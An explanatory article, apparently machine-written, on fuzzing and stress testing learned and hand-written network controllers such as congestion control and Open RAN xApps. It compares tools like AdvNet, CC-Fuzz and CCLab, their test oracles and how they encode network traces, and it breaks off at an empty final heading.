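# Fuzz testing and stress testing of AI-driven control loops in networked systems

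## What is an AI-driven control loop, and how is one fuzzed?

An AI-driven control loop is a repeated cycle in which software measures a network, uses a trained model to choose an action, carries it out and measures the result. These loops set sending rates, routes, radio parameters and device configurations. Fuzzing one means automatically running it under many generated network conditions to look for those in which it performs badly. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a fuzzer feeds a program random or malformed input until the program crashes. A network controller usually fails by making poor decisions for a while rather than by crashing, and each poor decision changes the conditions it faces next.

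A learned controller gets its decision rule from training data, while a hand-written controller follows rules that engineers devised. The same test tools work on both, and much of the published evidence concerns hand-written controllers.

### Loops at three speeds

Congestion control, the part of the networking software that sets how fast a sender transmits data, is the fastest of the common examples. Packets cross several links, and the slowest link, called the bottleneck, limits the whole flow. A link's bandwidth is the amount of data it can carry per second, usually measured in megabits per second (Mbps). Packets that arrive faster than the bottleneck can carry them wait in a queue, which is held in a buffer of fixed size. Once the buffer is full, the router drops new packets.

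The receiver acknowledges the packets it gets. The round-trip time is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement, including any wait in the queue. The congestion window is the most data the sender may have outstanding (sent but not yet acknowledged). Dividing the window by the round-trip time gives roughly the sending rate. For example, a window of 1 megabit (Mb) and a round-trip time of 20 ms give a rate of about 50 Mbps.

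A congestion controller cannot observe a network link directly, so it infers the link's state from delays, losses and the pace of acknowledgements. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe the control cycle in *CCLab*, a framework for testing such controllers. At a fixed interval, the controller collects measurements from the operating system, computes a change to the congestion window and sends it back. Meanwhile, the ordinary logic of TCP, the Internet's main transport protocol, makes finer corrections with each acknowledgement. The loop may repeat every few milliseconds. Among hand-written controllers, Cubic detects congestion from packet loss and Vegas from rising delay, while BBR sets its rate from estimates of the bottleneck's bandwidth and the smallest round-trip time. Among learned controllers, Aurora maps a history of latency, throughput and loss to a change of rate, and Orca adds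 a trained model to TCP that periodically adjusts the window.

Mobile networks run slower loops. Open RAN is a way of building the radio side of a mobile network from different vendors' parts, joined by published interfaces. Its specifications include a "near-real-time" controller that hosts third-party control applications called xApps. An xApp receives measurements such as a cell's load, throughput and number of users, and where necessary sends back control actions, such as handing phones over to a neighbouring cell (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2022, *Understanding O-RAN*). These loops take between 10 ms and 1 s, and one controller can affect the service of hundreds or thousands of phones. A second, "non-real-time" controller handles loops that take longer than a second, using applications called rApps.

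An agent built on a language model is slower still. An operator might let it read alarms and logs, rewrite a router's configuration, and check some minutes later whether the alarms have stopped. A controller can correct a bad window within milliseconds, but a bad configuration stays in place until the agent next checks. Testing a faster loop also yields more evidence in the same time. In one minute, a controller that acts every 10 ms makes 6,000 decisions, an xApp that acts once a second makes 60, and the agent may make one.

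### State, action, reward, policy

Researchers usually describe a learned controller in terms of reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a model by scoring the results of its actions. These methods model the controller's task as a Markov decision process, which *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) defines as $\langle S, A, R, P \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, or what the controller can know about its surroundings, and $A$ is the set of actions it can take. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and the transition function $P$ gives the probability of each next state after the controller acts. A policy, $\pi: S \to A$, maps states to actions, and training searches for a policy that collects a lot of reward.

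For a congestion controller, the state might be the last few readings of delay, loss and throughput. The action might be a change to the window, and the reward might be a sum that rises with throughput and falls with delay. The transition function describes how the network then behaves, including the effects of other people's traffic. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real networks fit this assumption loosely because a sender cannot see the queue or its competitors, so designers often give the policy some recent history to compensate.

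When a trained policy controls a system, each output affects the next input it receives. Most work on verifying neural networks, as Mazouni and colleagues point out, checks the output for one input at a time. This suits an image classifier better than a controller, because the classifier's output for one picture has no effect on the next picture.

### A link that drops from 50 to 10 Mbps

Suppose that a sender has a 50 Mbps link to itself, with a round-trip time of 20 ms and a very large buffer. The link falls to 10 Mbps, perhaps because a phone has moved behind a building. The controller keeps sending 50 Mbps for half a second before it responds. During that time data arrives at 50 Mbps and leaves at 10, so the queue grows by the difference:

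$$(50 - 10)\ \text{Mbps} \times 0.5\ \text{s} = 20\ \text{Mb}, \qquad \frac{20\ \text{Mb}}{10\ \text{Mbps}} = 2\ \text{s}.$$

The next packet waits 2 s behind those 20 Mb. When its acknowledgement comes back, the controller measures a round-trip time of about 2.02 s. The path accounts for only 20 ms of that. The controller caused the rest of the delay and must now respond to it.

If the controller cuts its rate to 10 Mbps, the queue stops growing but doesn't shrink, so every later packet also waits 2 s. If it cuts to 5 Mbps, the queue takes 4 s to drain. The controller also reacts to old information, because each acknowledgement reflects the queue as it was when the packet joined it, up to 2 s earlier. A controller that keeps cutting until the measured delay falls will therefore cut too far and leave the link idle.

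If a quicker controller on the same link responds after a tenth of a second, only 4 Mb pile up and the wait is 0.4 s. The same drop in bandwidth can therefore cause quite different delays under different controllers, so a tester cannot record one controller's delays and replay them to test another. The tester can set the bandwidth and the delay of the empty path in advance, but the queueing delay has to arise during the run.

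Buffer size also matters. If the buffer holds only 2 Mb, the queue fills in 50 ms, the wait never exceeds 0.2 s, and the router drops the other 18 Mb of the slow controller's excess traffic. A controller would register a mild problem if it measured delay and a severe one if it measured loss.

### Fuzzing ordinary programs

Programmers had tested programs with random input since the punch-card days of the 1950s, according to the thesis *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026). The word "fuzz" came later. One stormy night in 1988, Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was logged in to his office computer over a telephone line, and noise on the line kept putting stray characters into his commands. He was surprised that these characters crashed standard programs, and he set the problem as a class project.

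In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix by feeding them streams of up to 100,000 random characters from their program, fuzz. Between a quarter and a third of the utilities crashed or hung. The researchers counted any run that ended normally as a success, without looking at the output.

That last rule is a test oracle, a rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter from the same university, shows how coarse it is with the example of a Java compiler that would pass even if it produced the Gettysburg Address in Latin, provided it did not crash. With such a coarse rule, nobody has to specify correct behaviour in advance, but applying it still takes some judgement. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026),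 which used the original tools to test utilities written by AI agents, reports that the main difficulty was telling a real hang from a program that was waiting for input or working through a very large test case, so the researchers had to check reported hangs by hand.

Purely random input tends to fail a program's first format check and never reach the logic behind it, so modern fuzzers add feedback. A tester supplies a few starting inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer picks one, changes it at random (mutation), runs the program on the result (execution), and records which blocks of code ran. If the input reached code that no earlier input had, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. It then repeats the process. Coverage, the share of the program that the tests have exercised, thus guides the search.

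Crude fuzzing still finds failures. Wilson (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, reviews a repeat of the Wisconsin experiment about thirty years later, in which 12% of the utilities tested on Linux, 15% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD crashed or hung.

### What changes when the program is a controller

Each element of this recipe has to be redefined for a control loop. The input is now an environment trace, a time series of network conditions for the whole run. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026), another test framework for congestion control, defines a trace as a sequence of intervals, each with its own bandwidth, latency and duration, plus constants such as the buffer size. Describing twenty intervals takes sixty numbers. If each number could take only ten values, there would be $10^{60}$ traces, too many to test them all. A seed can be a trace recorded on a real network,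 and a mutation might move a dip in bandwidth half a second later. The timing matters because a dip that is harmless when the queue is empty can be ruinous when it is full.

Code coverage loses most of its value when fuzzing a neural network, because the network does nearly the same arithmetic whatever its input. Its first decision already executes nearly all of its code. The network stores what it has learned in its numerical weights, which code coverage doesn't measure.

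The oracle is the hardest part to replace. The controller in the 50-to-10 Mbps example never crashed or hung, so the crash-or-hang rule would pass it even though it performed badly. No controller could have performed perfectly on that link, so someone has to decide how bad the performance must be to count as a failure.

### Bugs in the software around the controller

A learned policy is a small part of a large program. It receives measurements through parsers, message routers and network interfaces, which can fail because of ordinary software bugs. In Open RAN, for example, the near-real-time controller passes messages between components with a shared library, and in version 4.9.0 of that library a packet with an invalid size field caused a crash. An xApp could send such a packet and disrupt the services that use the library, according to the bug report, O-RAN Software Community's *CVE-2023-40998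 RMR*. The developers fixed the flaw in a later release, according to O-RAN Software Community's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*, a public tracker that lists fourteen vulnerabilities, many of them crashes or denials of service. The community says on the same page that not all of its projects are meant for production use. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) mentions recent fuzzing tools made specifically for E2, the interface between this controller and the base stations.

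Some of these bugs depend on earlier events. In software-defined networking (SDN), one central program, the controller, directs many switches by exchanging control messages with them. *Learning-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Stateful SDN Controllers* (Ollando, Shin and Briand, 2025) explains that a controller may handle a faulty message well in normal operation but fail on the same message while recovering from a fault. The paper's tool, SeqFuzzSDN, sits between the controller and the switches and alters messages as they pass. It uses the outcomes to infer a state machine, a map of the controller's states and the messages that lead from one to the next, and plans further tests from this map. On two open-source controllers, ONOS and RYU, it found more varied failure-causing sequences in the same time than extended versions of three earlier tools.

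SeqFuzzSDN generates whole sequences, much as a tester of learned controllers does, but the sequences contain different things. Interface fuzzing sends messages that break the rules or come at the wrong moment, and checks whether the software keeps working. Decision testing, the subject here, keeps every message well-formed, changes the network, and checks whether the controller chose well. Ray and Seshan (2022) make this distinction in *CC-Fuzz*, a fuzzer for congestion control. They look for poor performance due to packet timing and loss, and leave bugs that need forged packets to other tools. In practice, the two kinds of testing overlap a little. Ahmed and colleagues were looking for bad performance when they found a bug in the Linux kernel that made TCP stop sending.

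### Fuzzing and stress testing, and where the tests run

Stress testing means running a system under deliberately severe conditions, such as the 50-to-10 Mbps drop, which an engineer might pick by hand. Running ten thousand random traces, most of them mild, is fuzzing. The two overlap when a program searches for severe conditions by keeping the traces on which the controller did worst and mutating them. This is called adversarial search, though it need not model an attacker. It is useful because it adapts to the controller under test. Chen and colleagues object that fixed scenarios, which are the same for every controller, can miss a weakness that only one controller has.

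A test also needs a network to run on. A simulator models everything in software, including the controller's code. Ray and Seshan used the NS3 simulator because it gives identical results on repeated runs, works quickly at moderate link speeds, and lets one machine run many tests in parallel. However, the simulator contains a re-implementation of the controller, which can have bugs of its own. CC-Fuzz found a fault in how Cubic updates its window that existed only in the NS3 version.

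An emulator passes real packets from real code over an artificial link. The usual choice in this literature is Mahimahi, which slows and delays traffic according to a trace. Emulation tests the code that people deploy, but a run takes as long as the trace lasts, and a busy processor can change the result. The same trace may produce a terrible result on one run and an ordinary one on the next, which misleads a search that learns from scores. A live trial uses a real network instead of an artificial link. Its conditions are the most realistic, but the tester can't control them, and failures affect real users.

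Three congestion-control tools combine these choices differently. CC-Fuzz uses a genetic algorithm to evolve link behaviour and competing traffic until a simulated controller performs badly. AdvNet trains an optimiser to find traces on which a real implementation, running in an emulator, performs far worse than a chosen reference. CCLab, which also uses an emulator, adds a second learned agent to the loop to distort the controller's measurements or change the network while the controller runs. The published experiments with CC-Fuzz and AdvNet test hand-written controllers, while those with CCLab compare two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, with hand-written ones.

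## What counts as a failure when nothing crashes?

A test oracle for a control loop has to compare performance with what the conditions allowed. If a tester uses a search program to find the trace on which a congestion controller delivers the least data, the program will soon return one with no bandwidth or 100% packet loss. Every controller does badly on such a trace, so the result is no evidence against the one being tested.

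Restricting the traces rules out some tests that no controller could pass. When CC-Fuzz varies a link, it fixes the total number of packets that the link can carry in a run, so the search can only change when that capacity is available. This excludes a link that carries nothing, but some of the remaining traces may still be too hard for any controller.

### Thresholds and invariants

Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, write the oracle for a policy $\pi$ on a test case $x$ as

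$$O(x, \pi) = TC(\text{exec}(x, \pi)) \to \{0, 1\}.$$

Here $\text{exec}$ runs the policy and returns the whole history of states, actions and rewards. The testing criterion $TC$ maps that history to 0 (pass) or 1 (failure), so the oracle evaluates a complete run rather than a single decision.

The simplest criterion is a fixed threshold. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses one for each of three simulated tasks, none of which involves a networked system. An underpowered car has to climb a hill within 200 steps, a two-legged robot has to stay upright for 300 steps, and a car in the driving simulator CARLA has to reach its destination within 200 steps without a collision. AgentFuzz, an earlier fuzzer reviewed in the paper, adds up the reward over a run and counts the run as a failure if the total is below a preset value.

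Thresholds suit tasks with a natural end point, which a network controller usually lacks. When the link in the earlier example dropped from 50 to 10 Mbps, packets waited 0.4 s under the quick controller and 2 s under the slow one. A limit of 100 ms would fail both controllers, while a limit of 1 s would fail only the slow one, and the link's properties don't determine which limit is right.

An invariant is a rule that should hold under all conditions, so a tester can check it without knowing the best possible performance. For example, Ahmed and colleagues say a controller should reduce its rate when the network is losing many packets. Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller follows such a rule for a whole range of inputs instead of testing it. However, many poor decisions don't break any rule that engineers have written down.

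Other oracles compare two runs of the same program. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a known change to the input should affect the output. In an example from Mazouni and colleagues, a program that adds $a$ and $b$ must give the same answer for $b$ and $a$, whatever that answer is. They also describe a test that adds rain or snow to a camera image and checks that the driving software's output stays the same. For a routing controller, one could swap the labels of two identical links and check that the traffic swaps with them. A controller that performs badly in a consistent way can still pass these tests.

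### AdvNet's score

AdvNet measures the reference gap, the difference between the performance of the controller under test (the target) and a reference for the same trace. For a measure such as throughput, where more is better, Ahmed and colleagues define

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{reference} - \text{target}}{\max(\text{reference}, \text{target})}.$$

For metrics where lower is better, such as download time, the numerator becomes target minus reference. Either way, a positive score means the target did worse than the reference, and the search looks for traces with high scores.

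Suppose a link offers 50 Mbps on average and the target controller gets 20. Measured against the link's capacity, the score is $(50 - 20)/50 = 0.6$, which looks serious. But if a rival controller gets 22 Mbps on the same trace, the score against the rival is only $(22 - 20)/22 \approx 0.09$, because the conditions were hard for both. Scoring against capacity does mean that the search no longer favors nearly dead links. If a link offers 1 Mbps and the target gets 0.9, the score is only 0.1.

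Ahmed and colleagues apply the formula to three use cases, each with its own references. The first is finding conditions in which a controller performs below what is possible. The reference can be a calculated optimum, which is easy to get for throughput because the tester chose the bandwidth. However, this optimum is too strict a standard on a changing link. When bandwidth suddenly rises, TCP needs time to discover the new capacity, and only a controller that knew the future could use all of it at once. Some gap is therefore normal, although a very large one may point to a bug.

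A rival controller is a more realistic reference because a real program has achieved its performance. But a rival can only expose weaknesses that it doesn't share, so a small gap against one rival is weak evidence that a controller is sound. When Ahmed and colleagues tested 17 Linux controllers against one another, weighting throughput and delay equally, only 6 of the 16 rivals revealed a large gap in BBR.

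The second use case is regression testing, which compares a revised controller with its previous version. Google's BBR, for instance, entered the Linux kernel in 2016 and had reached its third version by 2024. Developers often change code for reasons unrelated to performance, and then they expect no performance loss, even in rare conditions. Regression testing can show that a change made performance worse, but not whether either version performs well.

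The third use case is checking a specific design objective, mainly illustrated by a "do no harm" property. Multipath TCP spreads one connection over two paths, such as Wi-Fi and a mobile network, and adding the second path should never reduce throughput. The reference is the protocol's throughput with one link, and the target is its throughput with two. I find this reference cleaner than the others because the protocol could always have matched the one-link result by ignoring the extra link.

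The score for DChannel, a system that splits traffic between a high-bandwidth channel and a low-latency one, is based on download time. If a download takes 10 s over the high-bandwidth channel alone and 40 s over both, the score is $(40 - 10)/40 = 0.75$.

A score of zero doesn't always mean good behaviour. To look for unfairness, Ahmed and colleagues use a rival's throughput when it has the link to itself as the reference, and its throughput when it shares the link with the target as the target's result. If the rival gets 50 Mbps alone and 25 Mbps when sharing, the score is 0.5, even though the target took exactly half the link. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing what fair sharing would have scored.

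The result also depends on how the tester summarises a run. If a controller uses the whole link for a 60-second run except during a six-second stall, its average throughput falls by only 10%. Ray and Seshan measure low utilisation (the share of the available bandwidth that a controller uses) by dividing the run into time windows and averaging the worst 20% of them. With one-second windows, six of the worst twelve are empty, so the same stall halves the result. They chose this measure partly because overall throughput would favour traces that cause trouble early in the run.

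The measurement can also be wrong. Emulated runs vary, so AdvNet runs each protocol several times per trace, uses the median results, and tests the final trace again independently. The scoring code may also have bugs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tests the oracle, or scoring code, of a benchmark for language-model agents by inserting seven classes of defect. One class reproduces a fault that the code had actually contained.

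### Could any policy have passed?

Betten and colleagues point out that an unsolvable test gives no information about the policy that fails it. In a complex simulator, nobody can check by hand whether every input is solvable. Each CARLA input in the benchmark by Kang and colleagues consists of 66 numbers that set the conditions of the drive, including the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Some combinations may leave no safe way to reach the destination.

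Their solution is to run a second policy, trained or obtained independently of the one under test, on the same input. A failure counts only if this validation policy succeeds. For each task, they chose the available policy that failed least often on random inputs. The validation policies' failure rates were 0% for the hill-climbing car and the walking robot, and 2.5% for CARLA.

This check removes impossible inputs, but also feasible ones that defeat both policies. For example, two driving policies might both hit a lorry that pulls out in heavy rain, although a careful driver would have braked in time. The check would discard that crash, so the weakness would go unreported. Shared weaknesses matter because replacing one policy with the other wouldn't fix them.

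In the published results, the policy under test failed on 7.2% of random CARLA inputs. If the validation policy's 2.5% failure rate applies to the same mix of inputs, the check could discard between none and about a third of the failures of the policy under test. The share could be higher for fuzzed inputs, since a fuzzer searches for hard cases. Kang and colleagues call the strategy conservative, and their failure counts are best read as lower bounds.

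Using more policies narrows the blind spot. Betten and colleagues, who also worked with reinforcement-learning environments and not networks, accept a test case as solvable if at least one of $m$ policies passes it. They then score its difficulty as the share of policies that fail, unless all of them do. If $k$ of the $m$ policies fail,

$$\text{difficulty} = \begin{cases} k/m & \text{if } k < m \\ 0 & \text{if } k = m. \end{cases}$$

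With five policies, a case that four of them fail has a difficulty score of 0.8. A case that all five fail is discarded with a score of 0, the same score as a case that all five pass. If a sixth policy passed the discarded case, its difficulty would rise from 0 to 5/6.

Testers of congestion controllers can calculate the capacity of a link more easily than anyone can calculate the performance of a perfect driver. In the earlier example, the target got 20 Mbps and its rival 22. A validation check that required, say, 40 Mbps would discard the trace because both controllers failed. But even the better controller fell 28 Mbps short of the calculated optimum, so an engineer can examine the trace and decide whether the two share a fault.

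### When the goals conflict

Most congestion controllers try to achieve high throughput and low delay, and sending faster tends to lengthen the queue. An oracle has to settle how much of one is worth how much of the other. In some comparisons, Ahmed and colleagues use a weighted sum,

$$t\,\frac{\tau}{\tau_{\max}} + (1 - t)\,\frac{d_{\min}}{d},$$

where $\tau$ is throughput, $d$ is delay and the weight $t$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the maximum throughput is 50 Mbps and the minimum delay 20 ms. Controller A gets 45 Mbps with a delay of 80 ms, and controller B gets 30 Mbps with a delay of 25 ms. If only throughput counts ($t = 1$), A wins by 0.9 to 0.6. If both count equally ($t = 0.5$), B wins by 0.7 to 0.575. A search that uses the first weighting will therefore tend to report "failures" in controllers that deliberately give up throughput to keep delay low. Vegas, which slows down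 when delay rises, scored above 0.9 against every rival when delay had no weight.

Chen and colleagues ran into a related difficulty while designing CCLab's adversary. The learned controllers Orca and Canopy train on the reward

$$R_t = \frac{T_t - \lambda L_t}{B_{\max}} \cdot D_t, \qquad D_t = \min\left(1,\ \gamma\,\frac{RTT_{\min}}{RTT_t}\right).$$

$T_t$ is throughput, $L_t$ is the loss rate, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for loss, and $B_{\max}$ is the maximum bandwidth. $RTT_t$ is the smoothed round-trip time. The factor $D_t$ stays at 1 until $RTT_t$ exceeds $\gamma$ times its minimum, then shrinks as delay grows.

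The obvious reward for an adversary is $-R_t$, the negative of the controller's reward, and it was tried first. But very different kinds of damage can earn the same adversary reward. If a controller sends 40 Mbps on a 50 Mbps link without loss or excess delay, $R_t = 0.8$. An adversary can halve this to 0.4 either by cutting throughput to 20 Mbps or by leaving throughput unchanged and increasing delay until $D_t = 0.5$.

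In the experiment, the adversary could distort each controller's estimate of the minimum round-trip time by up to 50%. This mainly increased queueing delay for Orca and Canopy. For BBR and Vegas, it sharply reduced utilisation but also lowered queueing delay. A slower sender builds a shorter queue, so some of the lost utilisation may have been an ordinary trade for lower delay. There was therefore no sound way to tell which controllers' performance had degraded more.

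In the redesign, the adversary attacks utilisation and treats delay as a constraint. Chen and colleagues define queueing delay as $d_t = RTT_t - RTT_{\min}$ and give the adversary the reward

$$R_t^{\text{env}} = -U_t - \alpha\, p_t, \qquad p_t = 1 \text{ when } \max(\bar{d}_t, \tilde{d}_t) < \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ when not.}$$

$U_t$ is utilisation, $\bar{d}_t$ is the average queueing delay over a short window (five readings, for example), and $\tilde{d}_t$ is the most recent queueing delay. The threshold $\tau$, which no longer stands for throughput here, is the controller's average queueing delay without an adversary. A penalty $\alpha$ applies whenever both $\bar{d}_t$ and $\tilde{d}_t$ are below this baseline, so the adversary gains less by merely making the controller conservative. When the adversary changes the link's bandwidth instead of the controller's readings, no undisturbed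 run can supply the baseline, so the researchers take it from random bandwidth traces with the same range and smoothness limit.

The adversary can go below the baseline if it incurs the penalty. With distortions of up to 50%, Vegas's utilisation fell from about 71% to 60%, while its average queueing delay fell from 2.91 to 2.74 ms and its 95th-percentile delay from 6.45 to 4.42 ms. The redesign makes the controllers much easier to compare, but a little of the old ambiguity remains in this case because utilisation worsened while delay improved.

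Chen and colleagues also favour high utilisation over low delay when the two conflict. They argue that most TCP controllers serve bulk transfers over fast, long-distance networks, that the round-trip time is usually much larger than the queueing delay, and that most TCP applications aren't sensitive to latency. This argument is reasonable for file transfers but weaker for video calls and online games, whose packets may wait in the same queue as someone else's download.

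The paper's own test conditions, with a link delay of 10 ms, don't fit the argument about round-trip time very well either. Utilisation fell from 96% on random traces to 85% on the bandwidth trace that the adversary built against Orca, while average queueing delay rose from 12.65 ms to 61.54 ms. A user downloading a file would lose about a tenth of the speed, but a caller on the same link would face nearly five times the queueing delay. Once delay is above the floor, the adversary's reward doesn't depend on how far above it is.

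Those figures also don't show how bad the delay could get, because the adversary wasn't trying to maximise it. Chen and colleagues note that a different reward would let CCLab target delay or fairness, but leave this to future work. A test for delay-sensitive traffic would need the opposite constraint, with the adversary raising delay while utilisation stays at or below its baseline. Otherwise, a longer queue may just be a side effect of higher throughput.

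## How are edge-case network conditions built?

A test generator writes lists of numbers, and an emulator or simulator builds a network from each list. The encoding defines which numbers go on the list and what values they may take, so it limits what a search can find. For example, if the list has no entry for random packet loss, the search will not expose a controller that handles random loss badly.

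### Intervals or individual packets

AdvNet builds its traces from intervals. In most of Ahmed and colleagues' tests, each interval has a bandwidth of 1 to 100 Mbps, a latency of 5 to 100 ms, and a length of 0.5 to 2.5 s. The buffer size is fixed within a run and ranges from 500 to 10,000 across runs, presumably in packets.

These bounds exclude complete outages, geostationary satellite links with a delay of about 250 ms each way, and dips that last a tenth of a second, since no interval is that short. If the buffer unit is packets of 1,500 bytes, the smallest buffer holds 6 Mb, so the bounds also exclude shallow buffers that overflow before much of a queue has formed.

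The choice of bounds can determine whether a test finds a weakness. Earlier tests of DChannel, which splits traffic between two channels, found no problem when it ran with Cubic. Ahmed and colleagues allowed latencies of up to 125 ms on the high-bandwidth channel, and their search found a severe slowdown at 120 ms. When they brought that channel's round-trip time back below 200 ms, close to the conditions in the earlier tests, DChannel again performed better than the single channel.

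In CC-Fuzz's link mode, the list holds packet delivery opportunities, the moments at which the bottleneck link may send one packet. Ray and Seshan simulated runs of about 5 s at an average of 12 Mbps, which takes roughly 5,000 opportunities if each packet has 1,500 bytes. This encoding can place a gap of any length anywhere in the run, but it has no entry for latency. The path has a fixed propagation delay and a first-come, first-served queue, so packets always arrive in the order in which they left the queue. The encoding therefore can't represent the conditions with which AdvNet triggered the Linux bug that made TCP stop sending, where a sudden cut in latency let later packets overtake earlier ones.

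CC-Fuzz also has a traffic mode, in which the link's rate stays constant and the list holds the times when competing packets enter the queue. The two modes cause different problems. Suppose the link runs at 12 Mbps and the buffer holds 0.6 Mb. In traffic mode, no packet waits more than 50 ms, but a burst of competing packets can fill the buffer and make the router drop the controller's packets. In link mode, the link can pause for half a second, and packets already in the queue wait at least that long. Ray and Seshan keep the modes separate partly because this makes the results easier to understand.

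Both tools drop packets only when the buffer is full, so neither generates the random loss that is common on wireless links. AdvNet also assumes that the sender always has data ready, as in a long download, so it can't find weaknesses that depend on an application starting and stopping.

### Which encoding finds more?

Ahmed and colleagues compared the two encodings. CC-Fuzz's code wasn't available, so they re-implemented its link encoding inside AdvNet and kept the same search algorithm, parameter bounds and running time of about an hour. They calculated the score relative to the most that the link could have carried.

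| Controller | Best score, AdvNet's intervals | Best score, CC-Fuzz's delivery opportunities | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBR | 79.11% | 14.31% | 64.80 |
| Vegas | 84.71% | 27.29% | 57.42 |
| Cubic | 46.24% | 29.78% | 16.46 |
| Reno | 41.26% | 28.8% | 12.46 |

They give two reasons for the difference. Delivery opportunities don't represent latency directly, and changes in latency turned out to matter a great deal. A list of opportunities also contains more numbers, which makes the search harder. The best score against BBR was 14.31% with 25 opportunities but only 5.91% with 100.

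The result is good evidence about encodings under AdvNet's conditions but weak evidence about CC-Fuzz itself, because the re-implementation used 25 to 100 opportunities, compared with roughly 5,000 in one of CC-Fuzz's own runs. It also left out the competing traffic and CC-Fuzz's version of the search algorithm.

The time each run takes also matters. Emulated runs are slow, so AdvNet typically tries only hundreds of traces in a search. CC-Fuzz's simulator ran a generation of 500 traces in about 5 s on 32 processor cores, or about 360,000 runs an hour. At that rate, a long list is much less of a handicap. Intervals therefore look like the better choice for testing real code in an emulator, while packet-level lists make sense if runs are fast and the suspected fault depends on exact timing.

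### Corrupting the measurements or changing the network

AdvNet and CC-Fuzz change only the network, while CCLab can also distort the controller's measurements. Chen and colleagues call these environment-level and feature-level manipulation.

Altering a measurement shows how heavily a controller depends on it. Chen and colleagues chose the minimum round-trip time because Orca, Canopy, BBR and Vegas all use it. When the adversary could distort it by up to 5%, BBR's utilisation fell from 81.5% to 76.9%, while the other three each lost less than one percentage point. This suggests that BBR needs an accurate minimum and that small estimation errors could hurt its performance. Chen and colleagues consider 5% realistic for measurement noise and use 50% to find each controller's limits. The method can't compare these controllers with Cubic, which ignores delay.

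Altered measurements can also contradict each other. If the true minimum delay is 20 ms, a 50% distortion can raise the reported minimum to 30 ms even though the latest packet took only 22 ms. A correctly measured minimum is never higher than the latest reading, so a controller that fails on this input has a weakness that only faulty measurement software could expose.

Changing the network avoids this problem. The controller measures the real consequences of the change, so its readings are as consistent with each other as they are in normal use. The method also works on any congestion controller, whichever signals it uses, but a failure doesn't reveal which signal caused it. A tester can therefore use the two methods in sequence, first finding a damaging trace and then distorting one measurement at a time to look for the cause.

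### Traces written in advance and adversaries that react

AdvNet writes a complete trace before the run starts, while CCLab's adversary observes the controller and chooses the bandwidth one step at a time. In the example of the link that dropped from 50 to 10 Mbps, a reactive adversary like CCLab's can wait until the queue is long and then cut the bandwidth. AdvNet has to find the right moment by trial and error over many runs. But it gets the result of each whole run and can then revise any part of the trace, including the beginning.

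Ahmed and colleagues considered a reactive adversary for AdvNet but decided against it. AdvNet compares a target protocol with a reference, so the adversary would have to act on both while they run. Small timing differences put the two protocols into different states, and the adversary ended up learning from stale or mismatched information. CCLab avoids this problem because it runs one controller at a time.

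A reactive adversary is also less realistic because it times its changes to hurt one particular sender. The bandwidth of a real link may depend on other senders, but it doesn't normally change in this way. Chen and colleagues partly deal with this by recording the most damaging trace against each controller and replaying it as a fixed test for all of them. The recorded traces still did harm. Cubic used 86.8% of the link on the trace built against it, but only 75.7% on the trace built against Vegas, even though the adversary had not reacted to Cubic when producing that trace.

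### How fast may conditions change?

At first, Chen and colleagues let the adversary choose any bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps at every step. The adversary learned to switch the bandwidth back and forth between the two extremes. Almost any controller will perform badly on such a trace, so an engineer learns very little from it.

They then capped the average change per step. If $b_i$ is the bandwidth at step $i$, the average over the last $k$ changes is

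$$S_t = \frac{|b_t - b_{t-1}| + |b_{t-1} - b_{t-2}| + \dots + |b_{t-k+1} - b_{t-k}|}{k},$$

and the adversary must keep $S_t \le \delta$ at all times. In the main experiment, $\delta$ was 48 Mbps. Take a window of three changes, for illustration. The sequence 20, 60, 10, 50 Mbps has changes of 40, 50 and 40, which average 43.3, so it passes. The sequence 1, 96, 1, 96 has an average change of 95 and fails.

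The 48 Mbps limit still allows abrupt changes. A single jump from 1 to 96 Mbps passes if the bandwidth is steady before and after it, because the average change over the window is then $95/3 \approx 31.7$ Mbps. The limit even permits traces that vary more than random ones, since successive bandwidths drawn at random from the whole range would differ by about 32 Mbps on average. It does prevent constant swings between extremes, and a developer who wants gentler conditions can lower it.

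CC-Fuzz instead limits variation as it builds a link trace. It splits the run at a random moment, divides the delivery opportunities at random between the two parts, and rejects the division if either part has less than half or more than twice the rate of the whole. Suppose 5,000 opportunities cover 5 s, a rate of 1,000 per second, and the split falls at 2 s. If the first part gets 3,000 opportunities, the rates are 1,500 and 667 per second, which is allowed. If it gets 4,500, its rate is 2,250 per second, so CC-Fuzz divides them again. It then splits each part in the same way. Once a part is shorter than a set length, such as 50 ms, the limits no longer apply, because real links often send packets in bunches. The limits are relative to the part being split, so the rate can drift further from the overall average as the parts get shorter.

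Both rules cover only how much the bandwidth changes, not whether the overall pattern occurs in practice. Bandwidth that rises and falls in a perfect rhythm for a minute can satisfy either rule, even if no real link behaves like that.

Ray and Seshan suggest another check as future work: run several controllers on each trace and call the trace realistic if at least a few do well. This resembles the validation policies used to discard unsolvable tests, and it measures much the same thing. In their example, the check rejects traces where bandwidth starts low and later rises, since most controllers get low throughput on them. But a phone's bandwidth changes in the same way when it leaves a tunnel, so the check is better at identifying easy traces than realistic ones.

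### Changes that a real sender could make

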